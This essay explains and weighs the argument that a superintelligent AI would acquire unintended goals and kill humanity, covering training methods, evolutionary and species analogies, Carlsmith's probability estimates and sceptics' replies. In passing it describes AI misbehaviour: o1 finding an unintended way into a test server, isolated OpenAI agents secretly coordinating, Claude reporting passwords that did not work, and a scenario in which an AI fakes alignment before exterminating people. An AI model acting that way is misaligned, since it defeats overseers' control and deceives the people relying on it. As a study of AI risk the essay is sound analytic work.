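# Would a superintelligent AI's goals conflict with human survival? The argument and its evolutionary analogies

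## What is the argument, and who makes it?

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, though the heads of several AI companies say they intend to. Some researchers argue that such a system would probably have goals nobody intended, and that people would die as a result. The best-known defenders are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began working on the problem years before the current AI companies existed. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025.

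"Goal" in this argument implies nothing about feelings. A system has a goal if it reliably steers toward some outcome across varied circumstances, as a chess program steers toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays. Alignment is the match between what an AI pursues and what its developers intended it to pursue; misalignment is the lack of that match. In those terms the argument runs:

1. People can build a superintelligence.
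2. Intelligence brings power, so a superintelligence could overcome human resistance.
3. Training gives an AI goals that its developers did not choose.
4. Most such goals conflict with human survival once a superintelligence pursues them.
5. So if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, people will probably die.

The conclusion applies only if someone builds a superintelligent AI, and it comes with no date and no estimate of whether anyone will. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) sets out the three reasons Yudkowsky and Soares give for thinking people can build one: companies are trying and stand to profit, AI systems may speed up AI research itself, and no known law of physics prevents silicon from matching brains.

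Two analogies support much of the rest of the argument. The evolution analogy compares AI training with natural selection, which favoured reproduction and yet produced people who use contraception. It supports the claim that training yields unintended goals. The species analogy compares how a superintelligence would treat people with how people treat less intelligent species. It supports two separate claims, and a reader could accept one and reject the other. The first is that intelligence brings power, since humans rather than chimpanzees run the planet. The second is that a powerful agent can destroy others merely by wanting something else, since humans clear orangutan forests without disliking orangutans.

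*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, points out that the list also relies on an unstated assumption, that superintelligence comes with long-term goals. If developers could build a system that was superhuman at answering questions honestly and had no other aims, the argument would not apply to it. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about this assumption, and that the book barely defends it.

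### How developers make a language model

The AI systems in question are mostly large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. A large language model converts text into numbers and combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next word (strictly, each next fragment of a word). Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish.

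Pretraining, the first stage, teaches the model to predict text. Suppose a training document contains the words "the capital of France is Paris", and the model, having seen the first five, gives "Paris" a probability of 20 percent. A standard measure of the error is the negative logarithm of that probability, here about 1.61. The training program then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error $L$, and adjusts each weight $w$ a little in the direction that lowers it:

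$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Perhaps "Paris" now gets 21 percent, and the error falls to 1.56. This method is gradient descent. Over months and trillions of words, the small adjustments add up to a system that can continue almost any text sensibly.

After pretraining, a model does not reliably follow instructions, so developers train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers and receives a reward score for each from human raters, a second model that imitates human raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code runs. The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

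The score is the training objective. Nobody writes a goal into the model. If the finished system steers toward something, that tendency is in the weights because it accompanied good scores. This is most of what Yudkowsky and Soares mean when they call modern AIs "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the weights but very little of what the adjusted weights do. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to parents, who know how to make a baby but cannot read its character from its DNA.

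A model with opaque weights can still behave predictably in some cases. The Argument's reviewer points out that a chatbot asked for two plus two answers four every time. But developers can't inspect the weights to check how a model will behave. They can test it in the situations they think of, and for the rest they have to trust that it generalises as they hoped.

### Where the argument came from

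The worry dates back to the early days of computing. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1965 I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, suggested how machines could advance so quickly. He argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so its successors could improve very fast. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

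Neither man gave much of a reason why the machine would work against people. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal is better able to achieve it by staying in operation and acquiring resources. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom split the reasoning into two theses that writers still use. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that very different final goals give reasons for the same intermediate aims, such as survival and resources.

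Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought all this to a general readership, along with his "paper clip maximiser". O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us all*, retells the story: a stationery company instructs a superintelligent AI to make as many paper clips as possible, and the AI converts all available matter, people included, into paper clips or the means of making them. (O'Connell, who spent months among Bostrom's circle a decade ago, didn't buy it then.)

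In that story a person picks the goal, and the machine causes disaster by pursuing it too thoroughly. Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), the book that compared humanity's position with that of gorillas, was also largely about the danger of giving a machine a fixed objective. In the same year, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described a problem that arises earlier, during training. A system that developers train on one objective may come to pursue another, and the paper's example was evolution and human beings. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long numbered list of reasons to expect failure, relied heavily on the same idea.

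The argument changed somewhat between 2014 and 2025. The reply "nobody would give a superintelligence such a stupid instruction" has some force against the paper clip story but none against the later version, in which no instruction reliably becomes the goal. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) mentions several writers who think the arguments have drifted over the years. He sees some drift himself, but finds that the basic argument is still that advanced artificial agents would be very powerful, and that agents with bad objectives would have reasons to disempower people.

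### The book, chapter by chapter

The first of the book's three parts contains the argument proper, in six chapters.

Chapter 1, "Humanity's Special Power", is about what intelligence does. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes its parable, in which gods compete through the species they sponsor. The hominid-god announces that the game is nearly won. The other gods see an animal without armour, claws or poison, and the redwood-god objects that no creature will reach orbit until its metabolism can make rocket fuel. The authors' online *Resources for Chapter 1* says the chapter also discusses whether machines can become smarter than humans and whether intelligence has a practical limit.

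Chapter 2, "Grown, Not Crafted", covers training. Chapter 3, "Learning to Want", argues that AIs develop goals as they become competent. A winning chess engine defends its queen because doing so helps it win, and Yudkowsky and Soares call that "wanting". AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells one of their examples, in which OpenAI's o1 model was being tested on its hacking skill and found that the programmers had forgotten to start the server it was supposed to break into. The model found another way in, started the server and finished the task.

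Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", gives the evolution analogy in full. Ancestors who liked sweet food got more energy and left more children, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no nutritional value. The authors then imagine an AI called Mink, which its makers train to keep users chatting. With no complications, a superintelligent Mink cages people and makes them chat delightedly for ever. With one small complication, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it has no use for people. With another, it prefers nonsense strings that trigger whatever in it responds to good conversation. In the last version, it likes its partners angry, for no reason anybody could have foreseen, and the authors think real cases would be at least that odd. They also discuss how gradient descent differs from natural selection, as *Resources for Chapter 4* notes.

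Chapter 5, "Its Favorite Things", argues that an AI with strange goals could harm people without hating them. *Resources for Chapter 5* calls two points relatively central: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about people even slightly. The orangutan example illustrates this part of the argument.

Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", argues that people could not win the resulting conflict. Computer chips switch far faster than neurons fire, an AI can copy itself in minutes, and it might use technology that people have not thought of. Kraus quotes the comparison with a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. The book does not try to predict how an AI would win, arguing that one can be sure a strong chess engine will beat a person even if one cannot predict its moves. The rest of the book tells a fictional story of a takeover by an AI named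 Sable and proposes an international halt to the research.

Sympathetic readers disagree about which chapters succeed. The Argument's reviewer found the case for a superintelligence's power convincing but the case about its goals inconclusive, and remained unsure whether developers could shape what an AI wants. Astral Codex Ten's reviewer praises the chapters on goals but wonders whether the claim about goals is the step most people doubt.

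### Carlsmith's version, with numbers

Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, Carlsmith gave each step a probability, in a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. His argument concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer real power (science, strategy, hacking, persuasion), they make and carry out plans, and they understand what gaining power over people would allow them to do. A system could have all three without being superintelligent. Each probability in the table assumes that all the premises above it are true. The last column is simple arithmetic on his figures.

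| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive-looking ones that will | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
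| This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly all people | 40% | 12.8% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The six probabilities multiply to 5.1 percent, which Carlsmith rounds to 5. He doubts two steps most. First, he thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would catch many problems before release. Second, he thinks a trillion dollars of damage, which he equates to about six Hurricane Katrinas, would still fall far short of ending human control, and people would have time to respond.

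Because the result is a product, doubling any one factor doubles it, but changing a single factor can't take the total above 13 percent. Several factors have to rise together to reach anything like Yudkowsky and Soares's confidence. Setting each of the last four premises at 95 percent and leaving the first two unchanged gives 42 percent. If the first two are also treated as settled, which is roughly what the condition "if anyone builds it" does, the total becomes 81 percent. Treating the first two as settled but keeping Carlsmith's own figures for the rest gives just under 10 percent. So part of the apparent gap between "5 percent" and "everyone dies" comes from asking different questions, but the larger part comes from real disagreement about alignment and about whether people could recover from failures.

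Soares made that disagreement explicit in his comments on the report. He condensed its argument to three steps and gave them probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 percent, which multiply to about 77 percent. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used his own probabilities in the Alignment Newsletter and got 3 percent, then 4 percent after rethinking one premise. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10 percent without saying which premises' probabilities he had changed.

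Yudkowsky calls one problem with this method the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more steps lowers the total whatever the truth is. Carlsmith takes this seriously. He redid the calculation with three premises and again got about 5 percent, though he admits he was used to the longer version by then. He also points out that catastrophe could arrive by routes his premises leave out, which makes the figure a lower bound. His result ranged from about 1 percent with optimistic inputs to about 40 percent with pessimistic ones. The method is good at showing where two people disagree but weak as a forecast, and he says the numbers "should be held very lightly".

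His endpoint differs from the book's, too. Permanent disempowerment might leave people alive.

### Who believes what

In September 2026, Soares wrote in the online magazine Zeteo that if anyone builds smarter-than-human AI with anything like current techniques, "the most likely outcome is that everyone on Earth will die". In the same essay, he stated a weaker view, that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10 percent chance of extinction, and said this view had become mainstream among AI researchers.

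These claims need very different amounts of support. Suppose someone builds a superintelligence. Extinction then depends on whether it could overpower people, whether its goals would be unintended, and whether those goals would be deadly. If all three are equally probable, each needs a probability of about 80 percent to make extinction more likely than not, but only 46 percent to make the risk one in ten. A critic who argues the probability of unintended goals down from near-certainty to 50 percent has refuted the claim in the book's title, but if the other two probabilities stay at 95 percent, the risk is still about 45 percent.

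Few people publicly endorse the strong claim. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist's chance of being killed by AI was 99.5 percent. Astral Codex Ten guesses that MIRI's figure is around 95 to 99 percent and puts its own below 25 percent. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist, has said 99.99 percent, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

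The weaker claim now has prominent supporters inside the industry. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and was lead author of the 2019 paper on learned optimization, put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The estimate was his own, not the company's, and he rates the risk from present models as low, as Financial Express reported in *'AI could kill all humans'*. His estimate covers the next decade and is not conditional on anyone building a superintelligence, so it already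 allows for the chance that nobody builds one in that time. On that reading it is a stronger claim than the conditional 10 percent that Soares called mainstream.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Axios reports Hinton's own estimate as 10 to 20 percent, Elon Musk's as around 20 percent, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's as 10 to 25 percent. Such estimates refer to different outcomes. Amodei's is for a "catastrophic outcome", while other people who give them mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

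Some sceptics focus on who is making the argument. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, Marx suspects the industry's motives. The linguist Emily Bender, according to Prospect, objects that the news media treat industry insiders as the experts and critics as secondary. These are fair reasons to discount a company's statements about its own product. They apply less to Yudkowsky and Soares, who sell no AI and want a worldwide ban on building it, and they don't address the argument's premises.

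The psychologist Steven Pinker disputes a premise of the argument. He holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can know only what observation and experiment reveal, so it is misleading to talk of ever-greater intelligence. Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that each generation of models is plainly more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense, and that his own argument requires only this. Axios reports that Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks AI doom is "a lot less likely" than a nuclear holocaust. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims for AI, thought Coxon was exaggerating what AI is likely to do soon, but called Coxon's account disconcerting and plausible, in a passage quoted in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus*.

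Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies" because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, 2026). Hinton similarly told CNN that anybody who estimates the probability of extinction is making a wild guess. Such guesses could be too low as well as too high. Vermeer and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as routes to extinction. They found that an actor would have to overcome significant constraints on any of these routes, but wrote that the threats "cannot be ruled out".

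## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Gorillas are far stronger than people, yet their survival now depends mostly on what people decide. Defenders of the argument attribute this to differences between human and gorilla minds, and expect a superintelligence to have roughly the same power over people that people have over gorillas. Bostrom made this comparison in a 2015 radio interview, which Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* recounts and attacks. The essay reasonably objects that the comparison depicts people as helpless without explaining which abilities would make them so, or how a machine would turn those abilities into power over people who might oppose it.

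### What "intelligence" and "power" mean here

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence by two kinds of work, prediction and steering. Prediction is guessing what one will observe, and steering is finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. A driver on the way to the airport is predicting when she expects the car ahead to brake, and steering when she chooses turns that lead to the terminal. Consciousness and IQ are not part of the definition. Power here means the ability to bring about outcomes against resistance, which is close to the sociologist Max Weber's definition.

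The definitions of intelligence and power are uncomfortably close. If steering well means reaching the outcome despite any opposition, then greater intelligence brings greater power by definition, and we learn nothing about machines from the claim. It is informative only if people can measure intelligence in some other way and then check whether power follows.

Other definitions allow that check. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom defines intelligence roughly as skill at reasoning from ends to means, and an excellent reasoner may have no hands, money or allies. The AI researcher François Chollet prefers to measure how efficiently a system picks up new skills, because practice and prior knowledge can produce high scores on familiar tasks. As Notes from the Circus points out, a machine could rank high on one of these measures without ranking high on the other.

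### What made humans powerful

The best-known direct comparison of human and ape minds is *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Esther Herrmann and colleagues, *Science*, 2007). The researchers gave the same sixteen tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a reward as cups changed places or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as copying a solution an experimenter had demonstrated or following someone's gaze.

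On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68 percent correct, and the orangutans got 59. On the social tasks, the children got about 74 percent, the chimpanzees 36 and the orangutans 33. The gap was widest in social learning. After an experimenter showed how to get a reward out of a tube, most of the children copied the method, but hardly any of the apes did.

The set-up may have favored the children, since the experimenter was a member of their own species. Human adults are also far better than chimpanzees at physical reasoning. But Herrmann's team deliberately chose young children because they have had no schooling and relatively little time to learn what adults know. A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's. On these tests, the larger brain seems to have given the children very little advantage in tasks with cups and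 quantities, but a large advantage in learning from other people.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans owe their dominance much less to individual cleverness than to culture, meaning the tools, techniques and habits that people learn from one another and improve over generations. He gives the example of the Burke and Wills expedition, whose members ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. Local people gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern containing an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. The local method of preparing it removes most of the danger. The explorers gathered and cooked their own, but they skipped steps whose purpose they had no way of knowing, and they grew weaker even though they were eating their fill. Burke and Wills died, while John King, the one man who got home, had gone to live with the local people.

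Henrich and colleagues also tested the idea in a laboratory. In *Sociality Influences Cultural Complexity* (Muthukrishna and colleagues, 2014), ten generations of students learned to reproduce a complicated picture with image-editing software and wrote instructions for the next generation. Some students saw the work of one predecessor and others saw the work of five. By the tenth generation, the worst student with five predecessors did better than the best student with one.

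A defender of the gorilla comparison can answer that a difference in minds was still the root cause, because culture needs minds capable of it. Chimpanzees crack nuts and fish for termites in ways that vary from group to group, but they add little to the techniques they inherit. Henrich would agree with much of this, since he thinks genes and culture shaped each other. But his evidence does weaken the simple view that a cleverer brain takes over on its own, since someone twice as clever as Burke would probably have starved too.

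In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare an 1825 cavalry regiment with a modern army. The soldiers on both sides have the same kind of brain, but the modern army has two more centuries of accumulated technique and the factories to go with it. The comparison supports their argument in one respect, because it suggests that an AI with a large enough lead in technology could overpower people without having a godlike mind. It also weakens their argument, because the AI would have to get the technology and the factories from somewhere.

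### Do AIs have a counterpart to culture?

A language model absorbs more culture in pretraining than any person ever has, because it learns to predict a large part of what humanity has written down. It learns less of what people never write down, such as the feel of a weld going wrong. A developer can also put exact copies of a trained model on thousands of machines, whereas a surgeon can pass on her skill only by spending years teaching it. Hinton has said since 2023 that this difference worries him, because copies of a network can learn from different data and pool the changes to their weights, so each ends up with what all of them learned.

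Copies can also pool information without retraining. In *How To Navigate the Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal describes a July 2026 case in which a group of OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another worked out how to communicate and coordinate.

Copying a skill is easier than adding to it, though. In most current systems, the weights stay fixed after training. Anything useful a model works out during a job is kept only if the model leaves notes that other copies read, or if the developer later trains on the record. Identical copies also share their blind spots, and variety among teachers is important in Henrich's theory. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a chain of language models, each on text from the one before. The rarer material vanished first, and the output eventually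 became nonsense. Developers can avoid this by continuing to include human text, or by training only on output that passes an outside check, such as testing whether a program runs. So AIs have a counterpart to culture that spreads knowledge much faster than human culture does. For now, it depends largely on the developers, who decide what the next model learns from.

### Is intelligence one quantity?

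In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) argues that the fear of superintelligence comes from a mistake about what intelligence is. He says people treat it as an amount of power and extrapolate from animals to dull humans, clever humans, AI and finally omniscience.

Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* also argues that AI companies have never justified talking about intelligence as an amount. It cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who conceded in 1923 that intelligence, as a measurable capacity, is simply "what the tests test". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later collected some 70 definitions from experts and found no two that quite agreed. The essay argues that when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, ranks GPT-2 as a preschooler and GPT-4 as a clever high-schooler, he assumes that the steps between school grades lie along one line. OpenAI's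 chief executive, Sam Altman, assumes something similar when he says that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that went into it.

Alexander replies with evidence that mental abilities correlate. People who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the common factor *g*. He cites studies that found something like it in rats, across primate species, and in birds. For AI he cites Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, who found that one factor accounts for about 80 percent of the variation in models' scores on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. The research group Epoch publishes an index of models' overall capability based on a similar principle. Alexander adds that newer models often improve at skills nobody specifically trained them in.

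He also cites a 2017 parody by Garfinkel and colleagues, *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, which "proves" that no machine could be larger than a person because size has several dimensions. A snake is long but low, and we can't say whether a short fat person is larger than a tall thin one, but a cruise ship is clearly larger than any person.

The parody works against Pinker's strongest wording, and the argument for AI danger doesn't require a scale of intelligence with equal steps. Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, and diamond scratches glass even though the steps on that scale are very unequal. But a cruise ship is larger than a person in every dimension, and it's fair to ask whether an AI would surpass people in every skill. The 80 percent figure compares models only with other models. It shows that a better model tends to be better all round, but it would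 be the same if every model were hopeless at some skill that people have and the benchmarks leave out. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, rejects the single scale and argues that even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks. On this view, silly errors don't disprove great general ability, and a high score on an IQ test doesn't prove it.

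Alexander accepts that present AIs have uneven abilities, but he expects even their weak skills to pass the human level eventually as AIs continue to improve. That is plausible for any skill that keeps improving. Anyone assessing how dangerous a system is should look most closely at the weakest skill that a takeover would require.

The record of predictions favours Aaronson. Aaronson (2022), in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*, recalls that Pinker and Marcus were more struck by GPT-3's blunders, while he and Alexander were more struck by its abilities. Models at the time failed at questions such as how many trophies are on a table after somebody adds one to two, but GPT-4 could answer them. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *哈佛大学心理学家*, Pinker has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become. His error doesn't settle whether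 more capable systems would be able to overpower anyone.

### How far can thinking go without experiments?

The other half of Pinker's objection, that knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment, is stronger. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wrote in "That Alien Message" (2008) that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, as one hypothesis among others, by the third frame. Even if he is right, a few frames fit a great many hypotheses, so the system would need more observations to know which was true.

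Some prediction runs into limits that no amount of thought removes. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow roughly exponentially. If an error doubles every $d$ days, starts at $e_0$, and ruins the forecast when it reaches $E$, the forecast lasts for

$$T = d \log_2 \frac{E}{e_0}$$

With $d$ at two days, making measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the forecast by about 20 days. The gain is smaller for real weather, because the smallest errors grow fastest. But an agent can often achieve its goal without a forecast, just as a chess engine can beat an opponent whose moves it can't foresee.

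Defenders can also point out that people have made many observations they have never fully used. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about half a century, and could then predict in seconds or minutes what had often taken a laboratory months. But it needed those decades of laboratory work for its training data.

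AI has lately advanced very fast in mathematics, where progress doesn't have to wait for laboratory experiments. Alexander credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* still described the claim as unverified on 23 November. Three days later Zvi, in *AI #196*, treated the proof as done and reported that Anthropic had cut the version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the result stands, it is strong evidence of AI's ability to reason, but weak evidence that AI could speed up drug trials, which take years because treatments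 take time to affect the body.

### Friction, institutions and clever people

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the broadest case that real-world conditions limit what intelligence can achieve. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, building products that use it, and the slow process of organisations changing how they work. Factory owners took decades to benefit from electric motors because they first had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread in a similar way, and more slowly in uses where mistakes can kill people.

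Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power. A developer can build a very capable system and still give it few permissions, monitor it, and require a person to approve anything important. Modern people control their surroundings far better than their ancestors did with much the same brains, so Narayanan and Kapoor attribute human power to technology, as Henrich attributes it to culture. They conclude that people can use AI to increase their own power too.

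Most of this describes what happens when cautious organisations adopt a tool. A misaligned AI acting for itself would not wait for an organisation such as a hospital to approve its use. Limits on permissions help only if companies impose them and they work, and the July incident shows that isolation can fail at a leading company. Still, a rogue system would face many of the same obstacles as anyone else, including physical limits on the speed of construction, which it could not remove by ignoring regulations.

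Another objection is that the cleverest people do not run the world. Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a sceptical talk to web developers, gives the hypothetical example of Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Although he understands the cat far better than it understands him, he can't get it in if it doesn't want to go.

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, in *The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* (2023), matched the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men to the ability tests they had taken as conscripts. Ability rose with wages over most of the range, then levelled off at around 60,000 euros a year. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them. A similar idea, that intelligence has diminishing returns, led Hanania to his exchange with Pinker in *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*.

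Yudkowsky usually answers that the human range of intelligence is tiny. On a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, he puts the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, so we can learn little from differences among people about a mind well outside that range. Luck, health and family connections can easily outweigh a small difference in intelligence. Clever people also have to sleep and can't copy themselves. These points are reasonable, but they leave the argument dependent on the comparison between species, where culture accounts for much of the difference. Nobody has data on a mind far above the human range that lacks an industrial civilisation of its own.

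### How much ability has turned into effect?

METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks a model can finish. Kwa and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and found the task length at which each model succeeded half the time. For the best model in early 2025, that length was about an hour. The length for leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and newer models have far exceeded an hour.

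Half the time is a low bar for a conspiracy. The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that the results roughly fit a simple model in which an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of work. If $h$ is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, its chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

A system with an $h$ of ten hours would then be 99 percent reliable only on tasks shorter than about nine minutes. The same formula explains how $h$ can grow so fast, since halving the failure rate doubles it. The formula may underestimate the reliability of systems that notice and repair their own mistakes.

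Greater AI ability seems to have its most direct effects in cyber attacks. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that the models it tested completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organisations, with people choosing the targets and the AI doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

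Studies of ordinary work found much smaller gains from AI. Humlum and Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations that chatbots might change, and linked their answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. The study found no detectable effect on earnings or hours, and its data ruled out average effects larger than about 1 percent. In a METR experiment in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI tools. They took 19 percent longer when the tools were allowed, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them faster.

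Those two studies concern older systems, so they don't measure what AI can do in late 2026. They are still useful as a warning that impressive ability may not lead to finished work, because somebody has to check the output and fit it in with everything else. They are less informative about an AI acting alone. An attacker on a computer network doesn't have to wait for colleagues and needs only one way in, whereas a programmer's employer needs the whole product to work.

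### What an AI would still need

Overpowering humanity would be much harder than hacking a company. An AI would have to carry out a long plan against people who were watching for it and could change their behaviour once they noticed. It would also have to stay switched on. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard of the dispute, Pinker regards AI's reliance on chips and electricity supplied by people as insurance against an apocalypse. An AI that killed everyone tomorrow would soon lose power, so one that planned ahead would have reason to wait until robots could run the power stations.

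In Robbins's summary, Alexander answers that people will hand the power over. The scenario "AI 2027", which he helped to write, describes such a handover. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes it as an example of how far-fetched such forecasts are. In the ending he quotes, the AI waits until its alignment looks like a solved problem. It presides over cures for most diseases and an end to poverty, covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and only then kills people with biological weapons. By that last step, which readers may find as preposterous as Pinker does, the AI has the industrial base that today's systems lack, and it got much of it with human consent.

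People in the AI industry have also begun to worry about consent. Common Dreams reports that Alexander Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, and that avoiding one probably requires the whole industry to change course. If companies and governments put AIs in charge of laboratories, power grids and weapons, the AIs will need much less intelligence to overpower people, and the outcome will depend more on their goals.

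## Would a trained AI have goals, and could its developers choose them?

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that training a system to be highly competent also gives it goals, and that developers can't reliably choose which goals it gets. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A superintelligence without goals of its own might be a safe tool, and one that pursued exactly what its developers intended would be aligned.

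### What it means for a machine to want something

Stockfish, a free chess program, plays far better than any human. It looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and plays the move with the best prospects. It defends its king when you threaten it and takes pieces you leave unguarded.

Yudkowsky and Soares call this pattern of behaviour "wanting", whether or not the system feels anything. *Resources for Chapter 3*, on their book's website, adds that a system which wants something foresees obstacles and adapts as circumstances change. *The Road to Wanting*, another page on the site, says that thermostats and amoebas do this to a slight degree, but a rock rolling downhill doesn't. The rock stays put if it lands on a ledge, whereas a thermostat responds to an obstacle such as an open window by keeping the heating on for longer.

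By this test Stockfish wants to win, but only within chess. It does nothing to stop an opponent from unplugging it, because it calculates only chess moves. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, ask how such a program could ever act outside chess and threaten anyone. It couldn't, so wanting in the behavioural sense is not enough to make a system dangerous. The argument requires an AI whose model of the world includes people, computers and itself, and which steers toward outcomes in that world.

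### Does competence bring goals with it?

The book's main example here, retold in Changing Lanes' critical *Book Review*, is a robotaxi that has to drive from city hall to the airport. Engineers could train the car to follow a fixed list of turns, but that would work in Toronto and fail in Los Angeles. A car that builds a model of the streets and plans its own route would work in both cities and cope with a closed road. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a system that has learned to get past obstacles in general has, in their sense, learned to want to arrive.

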